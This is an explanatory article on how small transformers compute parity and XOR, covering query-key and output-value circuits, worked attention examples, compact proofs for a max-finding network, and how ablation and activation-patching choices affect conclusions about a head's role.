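# How small transformers compute parity: attention-head roles, query-key and output-value circuits, and what ablation shows

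## Parity and the parts of a transformer

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Engineers have long used parity bits to catch errors in stored data, and theorists have used parity as a standard hard case for circuits of limited depth. Since about 2020 it has also been a test case for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer for parity can be very small, with one to four layers and sometimes only a couple of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input. At that size, a researcher can hope to follow the whole computation from input to answer, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights and internal values produce its output.

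### The function

The parity of two bits is their exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. The parity of $n$ bits is $x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus x_n$, which equals the remainder when the number of ones, called the string's Hamming weight, is divided by two. For example, 1011 has Hamming weight 3 and parity 1. Flipping its last bit gives 1010, which has weight 2 and parity 0. The order of the bits doesn't matter, so 0111 has the same parity as 1011. Many papers write −1 for a one and +1 for a zero, which turns parity into a product. For 1011 the product is (−1)(+1)(−1)(−1) = −1, meaning odd.

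Full parity depends on every bit of the input, at every length, while sparse parity depends only on the bits at a small fixed set of $k$ positions. If the relevant positions are the first and third, then 1011 has sparse parity 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, although its full parity is 1. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) formally states the usual set-up, in which the learner must infer the relevant positions from random strings and their correct answers.

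Average sensitivity is a standard measure of how much a function depends on its individual bits. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) defines it as the number of positions at which a flip changes the output, averaged over all inputs of a given length. On four bits, parity scores 4 because every flip changes the output on every input. Majority, which is 1 when more than half the bits are ones, scores 1.5. A flip changes its output only if it moves the number of ones between 2 and 3. Each of the six strings with two ones has two such positions, and each of the four strings with three ones has three, which makes 24 over 16 strings. The function that returns the first bit scores 1. The gap widens as strings get longer. For $n$ bits, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt{n}$ for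 majority and 1 for the first bit. No function on $n$ bits can score higher than parity.

This makes parity an unusually strict test, because seeing only some of the bits gives no information about the answer. If you know three bits of a random four-bit string, the fourth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the parity is equally likely to be even or odd. The same three bits would usually determine the majority. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* applies this to sparse parity, where a learner who guesses a set of positions gets no signal about which of them are right unless the whole set is right. Similarly, if a network beats chance on random strings of some length, its output must depend on every relevant bit.

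Parity has another attraction for anyone trying to explain a network. The correct answer is never in dispute, and several short procedures for reaching it are common knowledge. One can keep a running XOR from left to right, or count the ones and check whether the count is odd. Nobody has a comparable written procedure for choosing the next word of an essay, so an explanation of a network that does so has nothing definite to match. An explanation of a parity network can be wrong in a way that others can point to. Nor is the function a mere curiosity: Hahn and Rofin note that every function on bit strings is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. (Training a transformer on full parity is notoriously difficult, which is one reason why so much of the literature builds such networks by hand.)

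### From tokens to logits

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which for parity are the bits plus one extra token that marks where to read off the answer. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) puts a token called CLS (for "classification") at the start. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) puts a question mark at the end. The network first looks up a vector for each token, called its token embedding, and adds a second vector that depends on the token's position. Without the position vectors, and if every position could attend to every other, the attention layers would treat the input as an unordered bag of bits. That would be enough to compute full parity, which depends only on the Hamming weight, but not sparse parity.

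The sum of the two embeddings is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the network keeps at each position and that every later component adds to. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ performs two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

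Here Attn is the attention layer and MLP is the feed-forward layer. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all components so far, and a researcher can examine what each term contributes.

Only attention moves information between positions. The feed-forward layer works on each position's vector separately, computing $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Chiang and Cholak describe a network by Rumelhart and colleagues (1986) that shows what such a layer can do for parity. The network has no attention and receives all $n$ bits at once. Its first layer has $n$ units, each of which adds up all the bits; the first unit outputs 1 if the total is at least 1, the second if it is at least 2, and so on. The second layer adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered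 ones. On 1011, the units output 1, 1, 1, 0, and the second layer computes 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1, the correct parity. For an even total, the terms cancel to 0. The design works for only one fixed length and needs a unit for every possible nonzero total. In a transformer, attention must also first bring information about all the bits to one position.

Most transformers also apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry and divides the result by their standard deviation (a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root prevents division by zero). Analyses of weights often leave it out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) justifies this by showing that everything except the division can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices, and that the division only rescales the vector. Leaving it out calls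 for some caution with parity, because dividing by a very small number can magnify a very small difference between two inputs.

The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector at the answer position into one score, called a logit, for each possible output token. The model outputs the token with the largest logit. With two possible answers, the sign of the difference between their logits determines the output.

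### One head, two matrices

An attention layer contains one or more heads, which work in parallel and add their results to the residual stream separately. Each head has four weight matrices: query $W_Q$, key $W_K$, value $W_V$ and output $W_O$. Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$. The head first computes a score for every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights by the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total:

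$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The number $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $A_{ij}$ for a given $i$ are positive and sum to 1; they say how strongly position $i$ attends to each position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is then a weighted average:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\; W_O W_V\, x_j.$$

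Elhage and colleagues pointed out that in this way of writing a head, the query and key matrices appear only as the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, and the value and output matrices only as $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The first product, the query-key or QK circuit, sets where the head attends. The second, the output-value or OV circuit, sets what the head adds to the residual stream when it attends there. A researcher can study the two separately, and in a one-layer network can multiply each with the embedding matrices to get a table with an entry for each pair of tokens. This table has nine entries for a parity network with the tokens 0, 1 and ?, compared with about 2.5 billion for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000. Position vectors, where the parity network uses them, add more entries.

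The two parts interact because the weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the input. To handle this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the network once, recording the attention weights, and running it again with those weights frozen. In a network without feed-forward layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. If such a network had the same attention weights for every input, its decision number $f$ would be linear in the bits plus a constant, and so $f(00) + f(11) = f(01) + f(10)$. XOR requires $f(00)$ and $f(11)$ to lie on one side of a threshold and $f(01)$ and $f(10)$ on the other, which is impossible when the two sums are equal. Any transformer that computes even two-bit parity must therefore use attention weights that change with the bits, a feed-forward layer, or both.

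As a worked example, suppose a head receives the three-token input 1 0 ? and the residual stream has four entries. The first three record whether the token is 0, 1 or ?, and the fourth starts empty and will hold the result. Position vectors are zero. Queries and keys have one entry each, so the square root is 1. The query is 1 at the question mark and 0 elsewhere. The key is 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) for a 1 and 0 for anything else. $W_{QK}$ then has a single non-zero entry, 1.10, in the row for ? and the column for 1. On the OV side, a 1 adds +1 to the fourth entry of the residual stream, a 0 adds −1, and the question mark adds nothing.

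At the question mark, the scores are 1.10, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 3, 1 and 1, which are divided by their sum, 5, to give weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The head adds 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 to the empty slot, changing the residual stream at the question mark from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0.4). If the key for a 1 dropped to zero, all the weights would become one third and the head's output would be 0, even though the OV part was unchanged. Switching the signs on the OV side instead would make the output −0.4 and leave the weights unchanged.

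| Input | Attention weights at "?" | Number added | Parity of the two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 ? | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0 1 ? | 0.20, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 0 ? | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 1 1 ? | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 | 0.86 | 0 |

If $c$ is the Hamming weight, the head adds $(4c-2)/(2c+3)$. This value increases with $c$, so no threshold separates 0.40 ($c=1$) from both −0.67 ($c=0$) and 0.86 ($c=2$). Better weights would not let the head compute parity. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that a one-layer attention network with no feed-forward layer needs exactly $k$ heads to compute the parity of $k$ bits, regardless of vector size or arithmetic precision.

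The lower bound relies on the fact that knowing only some of the bits doesn't help predict their parity. Each of the $k$ heads contributes a fraction whose numerator and denominator are sums of terms that each depend on at most one bit. The denominators are positive, so multiplying through by all of them preserves the sign of the decision and turns it into a sum of products with $k$ factors each. With $k+1$ bits, every product leaves out at least one bit. If we add up a product's values over all inputs, with a minus sign for inputs of odd parity, each input cancels with the one that differs only in the missing bit, so the total is zero. The total for the whole decision is therefore also zero, but it would be positive if the network got every parity right, so $k$ heads can't compute the parity of $k+1$ bits.

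Adding a feed-forward layer after the attention changes how many heads parity requires, but a fixed one-layer transformer still cannot compute parity at every input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues showed that the average sensitivity of any such transformer on inputs of length $n$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors, whereas parity has average sensitivity $n$.

### Uniform attention gives a fraction

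The obvious first step towards parity is to count the ones, and a head can almost do this. If the query and key matrices are zero, all scores are zero, so softmax gives each of the $n$ positions weight $1/n$. If the OV part contributes 1 for a one and 0 for anything else, the output is $c/n$, where $c$ is the number of ones. Chiang and Cholak use such a head as the first step of their construction. It cannot return $c$ itself because the weights sum to 1 whatever the length or, as they put it, "attention always averages".

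The fraction of ones in a string doesn't determine its parity when the length can vary. Leaving the extra token aside, 1011 and 10111011 both give 0.75, but the first has three ones and odd parity, while the second has six ones and even parity. Writing any string twice keeps the fraction the same and makes the parity even. Majority depends only on whether the fraction exceeds one half, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that a single uniform head is enough to compute it. For parity, even at a known length $n$, counts that differ by one give fractions only $1/n$ apart. In a string of 1,000 bits, 500 ones and 501 ones give 0.500 and 0.501, but have opposite parities. Hahn and Rofin extend average sensitivity to functions with real-valued outputs, and by that measure the mean of the bits has an average sensitivity of $1/n$, compared with $n$ for parity.

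The network also needs the length, which averaging can supply. If exactly one token in the sequence carries a marker, a uniform head that averages the marker returns $1/n$, where $n$ includes that token. Chiang and Cholak use the CLS token this way. With $c/n$ and $1/n$ both in the residual stream, a feed-forward layer can test, say, whether $c$ exceeds 2 by checking whether $c/n - 2/n$ is positive. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) generalizes this method. If position 1 has the value $f(1)$ and each later position $i$ has the value $i f(i) - (i-1) f(i-1)$, the values up to position $n$ add up to $n f(n)$, so a uniform head returns $f(n)$ for any function $f$ of the length.

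### Circuits and learned algorithms

"Circuit" also has a wider meaning than in "QK circuit". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it to mean a subgraph of a network, made up of features (properties of the input that the network's internal values track) and the weights that connect them. The paper reported circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that compute AND, OR and XOR over visual features. In transformers, as Barez and colleagues define the term, a circuit's nodes may also be whole heads or feed-forward layers that together contribute to a particular behaviour. A parity circuit in this sense might consist of two heads and a few feed-forward units, and each head would have its own QK and OV circuits.

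Finding the parts of a network is a different task from explaining what they compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the two as separate phases, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the whole field by the second, as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand. The claim that a network has learned an algorithm belongs to this second task. It means that training produced weights that carry out a procedure a person could write down, that identifiable internal values hold the procedure's intermediate results, and that later parts of the network use those values. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) points out that this assumes some algorithm simpler than the full network explains the behaviour and a sparse subset of the network executes it. Either assumption may be false for a trained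 network.

Different procedures for computing parity should produce different values inside a network. On input 1011, a network that counts should contain a value that stands for three ones, such as the fraction 0.75. A network that keeps a running XOR should contain the parities of the successive prefixes, 1, 1, 0 and 1. A network that has memorized all sixteen four-bit strings need not contain either. All three give the same answers on four bits, so accuracy at that length cannot distinguish them. Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits are still falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing the weights will do. Researchers can test predictions of this kind with ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and activation patching, which copies an internal value from the run on one input into the run on another.

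## How a head's role is read from its weights and tested by ablation

To find out what an attention head does, researchers multiply out its QK and OV circuits into tables over tokens, form a hypothesis from the tables, and test it by interfering with the network. The procedure is easier to follow on a simpler task than parity, such as returning the largest number in a short list. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied it to transformers that do this task and explained them well enough to prove guarantees about their accuracy.

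### A network that finds the largest number

These transformers have one layer, one head and no feed-forward layer. The input is a list of four integers between 0 and 63, and the answer is the output at the last position. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. Average accuracy over all possible lists was 99.92%, so the networks can't simply have memorized the answers.

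Write $e_t$ for the embedding of token $t$, $p_j$ for the vector of position $j$, $q$ for the last token and $W_U$ for the unembedding. The attention scores at the last position, and the logits there, are

$$s_j = \frac{(e_q+p_4)^\top W_{QK}\,(e_{t_j}+p_j)}{\sqrt{32}}, \qquad \text{logits} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} A_j\, W_U W_{OV}\,(e_{t_j}+p_j) \;+\; W_U(e_q+p_4).$$

The final term is the direct path, through which the last token affects the logits without going through the head. To separate tokens from positions, Gross and colleagues added the average position vector to every attended token's embedding and treated only each position's difference from that average as positional. This gives five tables.

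| Table | What an entry gives | Measured size |
|---|---|---|
| QK, tokens | Score of an attended token, for a given last token | Rises by 1.236 per step up in the attended token |
| QK, positions | Change in score due to the attended position | 0.31 on average |
| OV, tokens | Logits added by attending fully to a token | A token's own logit exceeds the others by 21.68 on average |
| OV, positions | Logits added because of the attended position | Negligible |
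| Direct path | Logits added by the last token itself | About 2.54 |

Nearly all of the 64 × 64 token QK table follows one pattern. A singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of patterns, each of which multiplies a value for the row by a value for the column. The largest pattern had a singular value (its overall size) of about 7,800, and the next largest had one of about 13. The row values in the largest pattern were almost identical, so the last token has hardly any influence on where the head attends. The column values rose with the attended number. Each step up adds 1.236 to the score, and because softmax exponentiates scores, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

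In almost every row of the token OV table, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so attending to a number raises that number's own logit most. The rows for numbers up to about 6 are exceptions, but they matter only when all four numbers in a list are that small, which happens in roughly 0.01% of lists. Together, the tables describe an algorithm in which the head attends to larger numbers and copies them.

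On the list 10, 40, 42, 41, the head gives about 73% of its attention to 42, 21% to 41 and 6% to 40. With the average sizes in the table, 42 leads 41 by about 0.73 × 21.7 − 0.21 × 21.7 ≈ 11 logits, which is more than the direct path could plausibly overturn. On the list 41, 42, 41, 41, the single 42 gets 53% of the attention and the three 41s share 47%, so 42 leads by only about 1.5 logits. Under this algorithm, errors are therefore more likely on lists like the second, which are very rare (252 of the 16.8 million).

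Tables for language models are too large to inspect in this way. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying heads by computing the eigenvalues of the OV table, the factors by which it scales certain combinations of tokens without otherwise changing them. Positive eigenvalues suggest copying, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. The measure is imperfect because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

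### Proof as a test of the explanation

Small terms could still add up to errors on lists that nobody has examined. Running the network on every list would show whether they do, without using the explanation. Gross and colleagues instead used the explanation to shorten the check.

Suppose the correct answer competes with one particular wrong answer. Let $m_j$ be the lead that the correct answer would gain if the head attended only to position $j$, and let $d$ be its lead from the direct path. The correct answer wins if $\sum_j A_j m_j + d > 0$. Multiplying by the softmax denominator, which is positive, turns this into

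$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(m_j+d) > 0,$$

with a separate term for each position. Leave the position terms aside and fix the largest number and the last number. If the two remaining positions hold $a$ and $b$, the sum lies exactly halfway between its value with $a$ in both positions and its value with $b$ in both. A network that gets both of those lists right must also get the mixed list right.

So it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst ordering of each to cover the position terms. This took about four million times fewer arithmetic operations than running every list, and proved an accuracy of at least 95.3%, averaged over the 151 networks. The gap between 95.3% and 99.92% is mostly lists that can't be certified this way and so count as errors.

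Still shorter proofs rely more on the explanation. One that replaced the token QK table with a low-rank approximation, built on its largest pattern, and bounded the remaining error guaranteed only 67.5% accuracy. Among proofs that relied on a single pattern, the guarantee was better for networks whose table was closer to a single pattern, which suggests that it measures how well the explanation fits. Gross and colleagues call this approach a pessimal ablation, in which whatever the explanation leaves out takes the values that would do the most harm. A low guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high one is strong evidence for it. When they simplified the embedding, query and key matrices separately, the worst-case errors compounded until the guarantee was useless, even though the actual errors were small.

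### What to put in a component's place

Few networks allow such proofs, so the usual test is ablation. Gross and colleagues also used ablation. When they set the positional part of the QK circuit to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. Zero was a natural choice because they had already subtracted the average position vector, but most components have no equally clear neutral value.

Ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and a poorly chosen value can itself harm the network's performance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes deletion, the loss of information that later components need, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component contributed. A spoofed value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other internal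 values and produce a state that never arose in training.

The one-head example from the previous section shows the difference. On the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, that head adds −0.67, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.86 to the residual stream. The network computes XOR if we add a feed-forward layer that gives "odd" a lead of 10 logits when this number is between −0.2 and 0.5, gives "even" a lead of 10 when it is below −0.5 or above 0.8, and changes linearly in between. The table shows the effects of several interventions, with loss defined as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

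| Intervention | Number passed on for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Correct | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.67, 0.40, 0.40, 0.86 | 4 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Zero ablation | 0 for all | 2 of 4 | 5.00 |
| Mean ablation | 0.25 for all | 2 of 4 | 5.00 |
| Resample ablation | The number from a random input | 2 of 4 on average | 5.00 |
| Optimal ablation | 0.65 for all | Tied on all four | 0.69 |
| Equal attention to all tokens | −0.67, 0, 0, 0.67 | 4 of 4 | 0.07 |
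| 01 and 10 exchange attention weights | −0.67, −0.40, −0.40, 0.86 | 2 of 4 | 1.68 |

The feed-forward layer here treats zero as strong evidence for "odd", which violates zero ablation's assumption that zero is neutral. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that zero ablation can also push a network far from its usual internal states.

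Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs. This removes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they share, so the choice of inputs matters. The average may not be a typical value, though. In the example network it is 0.25, which no input produces. Resample ablation avoids that problem by using the output from another randomly chosen input. Each value is realistic by itself, but it may carry the other input's answer. Counterfactual ablation deliberately picks an input that differs from the original only in what matters for the task. This reduces clashes with the rest of the network, but the substitute still contains some information about the original input.

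Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the lowest average loss. In the example this constant is 0.65, at which the feed-forward layer gives both answers equal probability and the loss is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). All of that loss comes from removing the head's information. The other 4.31 of loss under zero, mean or resample ablation comes from spoofing.

Li and Janson measured a similar gap in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on indirect object identification. The model reads that John and Mary went to the store and that John bought flowers for someone, and must supply "Mary". For the median component, the loss increase from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the increase from zero ablation, 17.7% of that from resample ablation and 33.0% of that from mean ablation. All four methods completely remove the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the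 extra loss from the other three methods to spoofing.

The constant has to be found with a small training run. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps. Optimal ablation therefore measures the least damage that losing a component could cause on a chosen task, and the fitted constant may supply a helpful default that the unmodified network never uses.

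### Patching values, paths and attention weights

Activation patching tests what an internal value causes by copying it from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two prompts, one about the location of the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. The researcher runs the model on each, then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one internal value copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied value was enough to cause the change in that context. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation among the method's other names.

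For parity, the two inputs could be 1011 and 1010, which have opposite parities. Choosing the second string at random would work less well, because half of all strings have the same parity as the first. Patching between two strings with the same parity should not change the answer, even at a component that holds the complete answer.

The direction of patching also matters. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe noising, which puts a corrupted value into a normal run to test whether a component is necessary, and denoising, which restores a normal value in a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, noising one has no effect but denoising one repairs the answer. If the network needs both, noising one breaks the answer and denoising one fails to repair it. (A two-head XOR network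 without a feed-forward layer needs both, since Rajaraman and colleagues proved that one head is too few.)

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives. Path patching replaces the output only along chosen connections, such as the one from a first-layer head to a single second-layer head. Miller and colleagues also separate the connections into a head's query, key and value inputs, so a test can target what determines the head's attention or what it copies. The number of complete paths through a network grows exponentially with its depth, so testing them all is feasible only in shallow models.

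Researchers can also test a head's QK and OV parts directly. They ablate the QK part alone by keeping the value vectors and replacing the attention weights with others, such as equal weights or those from a different input. They ablate the OV part alone by freezing the attention weights at their normal values and replacing the head's output.

Elhage and colleagues applied their frozen-weights method to a two-layer attention-only model. In the first run with frozen attention weights, they saved each head's output but added zero to the residual stream in its place, which left only the direct path. In the next run, they added the saved outputs, which restored paths through one head but not through two heads in succession. Comparing the losses showed that information copied through two heads in a row contributed little. The experiment does not measure how much first-layer heads matter by changing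 where second-layer heads attend, because the frozen attention weights already include that influence.

The last two rows of the example table show ablations of the QK part, with opposite results. Making attention equal leaves all four answers correct, because the OV part already distinguishes a one from a zero. Exchanging the attention weights of 01 and 10 makes both answers wrong, because the head then attends mostly to the zero and outputs −0.40, which no real input produces. The head attends more to ones than to zeros, but the network doesn't need that preference to answer correctly. Heavy attention is also a poor guide to importance in language models. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review experiments in which very different attention weights gave the same predictions.

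### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A circuit is necessary for a task if ablating it destroys performance, and sufficient if performance survives when researchers ablate everything else. Removing any large part of a network does some harm, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measure necessity against a control:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with a random set ablated} - \text{accuracy with the circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the full network}}.$$

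The random set lies outside the circuit and contains the same number of components of each type. Guessing scores 50% on parity, so deleting the information completely should lower accuracy to about one half. A score near zero would mean that the ablation had reversed the answers but left the information intact.

Passing this test doesn't show that a circuit implements an algorithm for the task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of heads and whole feed-forward layers were necessary for most tasks, but ablating another task's circuit did almost as much harm. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they found the circuits. Evidently, the models use many of the components in these circuits for every task.

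A faithfulness score usually measures sufficiency by degree. Miller and colleagues compare the lead of the correct answer over a wrong one in the ablated network, $F$, with the same lead in the full model, $M$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{correct}} - F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}} - M_{\text{incorrect}}}.$$

A score of 100% means the circuit reproduces the correct answer's full lead over the wrong one. Below zero, the circuit scores the wrong answer higher, and above 100%, it gives the correct answer a larger lead than the full network does. An average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent for the best-known circuit for indirect object identification.

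### When other heads compensate

An ablation can miss a component that matters. If two heads supply the same information, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both severely harms performance. Kadem and Zheng point out that importance is not a property of a single head in such cases. They describe an experiment on the 144 heads of the language model BERT in which removing most heads individually did little harm, but this doesn't mean that all of those heads could be removed together.

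Redundant heads do the same work in the normal run, whereas a later component compensates when it changes its output in response to the ablation and makes up for the loss. Heads in the same layer may be redundant, but they can't compensate for one another because they work in parallel and never receive each other's output. In a one-layer network, only the feed-forward layer can react to a missing head. In a deeper network, a researcher can remove the head twice, first with later components held at their normal values and then with them free to change. If the damage is much greater when they are held fixed, they were compensating. Ablating heads in pairs tests for redundancy.

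The opposite error is to conclude that a component matters when the replacement itself caused the damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, warns that breaking a behaviour by pushing a model into unfamiliar internal states reveals little about the relevant circuit. The exchanged attention weights in the example are a small case of this. More realistic replacements help, as does trying several kinds. If only one kind of ablation breaks the network, the damage may come from the replacement rather than from the loss of the component.

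### How far scores depend on the ablation

The choice of method can change the conclusion. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way the input is corrupted could lead to very different results. Miller and colleagues then re-scored the indirect-object circuit, whose discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. They ablated connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages, or ablated every token position instead of selected ones. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

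Later work also shows that a circuit's score can depend heavily on how it is tested. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests its circuits by giving every excluded connection the value from an altered prompt. Under mean ablation instead, its circuits for a Python documentation task scored 0.00 in two language models, while a circuit for the same task in a third model still scored 0.92. Circuits that performed well under different ablations generally retained most of the network, which makes them less useful as explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy could be up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept all outgoing connections of the circuit's components instead of only those the search had selected.

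The choice of ablation method also affects which circuit a search finds. In one comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), changing both the patching method and the way scores were combined across examples produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, where 1 means identical circuits and 0 means no shared connections. Li and Subramani, however, reached the same conclusions with zero and mean ablation. Even with a fixed method, several circuits may fit one network equally well.

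Miller and colleagues argue that part of this disagreement is legitimate, because the choice of ablation helps define the task. They examined a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It was compiled from a program in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One connection in the network carries only information about position. Resample ablation leaves that information unchanged, because position 3 is position 3 in every input, so the connection appears unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection appears essential. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but they recovered the correct circuit perfectly once "correct" was defined with the same ablation as the search.

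The same ambiguity arises with parity. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, a uniform head can supply $1/n$, which the network needs to determine parity from the fraction of ones. If every test string has the same length, that head's output is constant, so mean and resample ablation would leave it unchanged and the head would appear to do nothing. Zero ablation, or resampling from strings of other lengths, would show that the network depends on it.

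## XOR with two attention heads

A one-layer transformer without a feed-forward layer needs two attention heads to compute XOR. There are only four inputs, and each head contributes one number that affects the output, so the computation can be worked out by hand. Several quite different pairs of heads can compute XOR, and the effect of removing one head depends on the pair. XOR is therefore a useful test of what ablation can reveal about a head's role.

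### Why one head fails

The network receives two bits and a question mark, and the answer comes from the question mark's position. For bit $i$, let $r_i(x_i)$ be the exponential of its attention score, and let $v_i(x_i)$ be the decision number the head would produce by attending to that bit alone. The question mark's own values, $r_?$ and $v_?$, are the same for every input. The head produces the weighted average

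$$g(x_1,x_2) = \frac{r_?v_? + r_1(x_1)v_1(x_1) + r_2(x_2)v_2(x_2)}{r_? + r_1(x_1) + r_2(x_2)}.$$

A linear read-out answers 1 when $g$ exceeds some threshold $\theta$. (The question mark's embedding also reaches the output directly, but it never changes, so it only shifts $\theta$.) The denominator is positive, so multiplying through by it preserves the decision, and the network answers 1 exactly when

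$$h(x_1,x_2) = r_?(v_?-\theta) + r_1(x_1)\big(v_1(x_1)-\theta\big) + r_2(x_2)\big(v_2(x_2)-\theta\big) > 0.$$

The function $h$ is the sum of a constant, a term for the first bit, and a term for the second. Therefore $h(00)+h(11) = h(01)+h(10)$, because both sides contain the same terms. XOR requires the left side to be zero or negative and the right side to be positive, so the two sides cannot be equal. This argument does not depend on the size of the vectors or the precision of the arithmetic.

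The same identity showed that a network with frozen attention weights cannot compute XOR. Multiplying through by the softmax denominator extends the argument to a head whose attention weights depend on the input bits.

One head can still compute OR or AND. The example head from the first section outputs −0.67, 0.40 and 0.86 for inputs with zero, one and two ones, so a threshold of 0 gives OR and a threshold of 0.6 gives AND. OR differs from XOR only on the input 11, so a single head can get three of the four answers right.

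The proof depends on the question mark supplying the query. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) studies layers in which the last bit supplies the query, so the score of an earlier bit can depend on both bits. One head can then compute XOR by attending mostly to the first bit when the bits differ and mostly to the last bit when they agree. If the position vectors make the first position contribute +1 and the last −1, the output is positive when the XOR is 1 and negative when it is 0.

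### Two soft detectors

With the question mark restored, one head can handle the 0s and the other the 1s. The zeros head gives a score of 1 to every 0 and a score of 0 to everything else, and it adds 1 when it attends to a 0 and nothing otherwise. The ones head does the same for 1s. The read-out sums the two heads' outputs and returns 1 if the total exceeds 1.

On the input 01, the exponentials of the zeros head's scores are 2.718, 1 and 1. The 0 therefore gets 2.718/4.718 = 0.576 of the attention, which is the head's output. On 00, the two zeros together get 5.437/6.437 = 0.845.

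| Input | Zeros head | Ones head | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 ? | 0.845 | 0 | 0.845 | 0 |
| 0 1 ? | 0.576 | 0.576 | 1.152 | 1 |
| 1 0 ? | 0.576 | 0.576 | 1.152 | 1 |
| 1 1 ? | 0 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0 |

The circuit can tell different bits from equal ones because each head's output rises less for a second matching bit than for the first. The first 0 in a string raises the zeros head's output by 0.576, but a second 0 raises it by only 0.269 because the two zeros share the head's attention. Two different bits therefore produce the larger increase in both heads, while two equal bits produce both increases in one head and none in the other.

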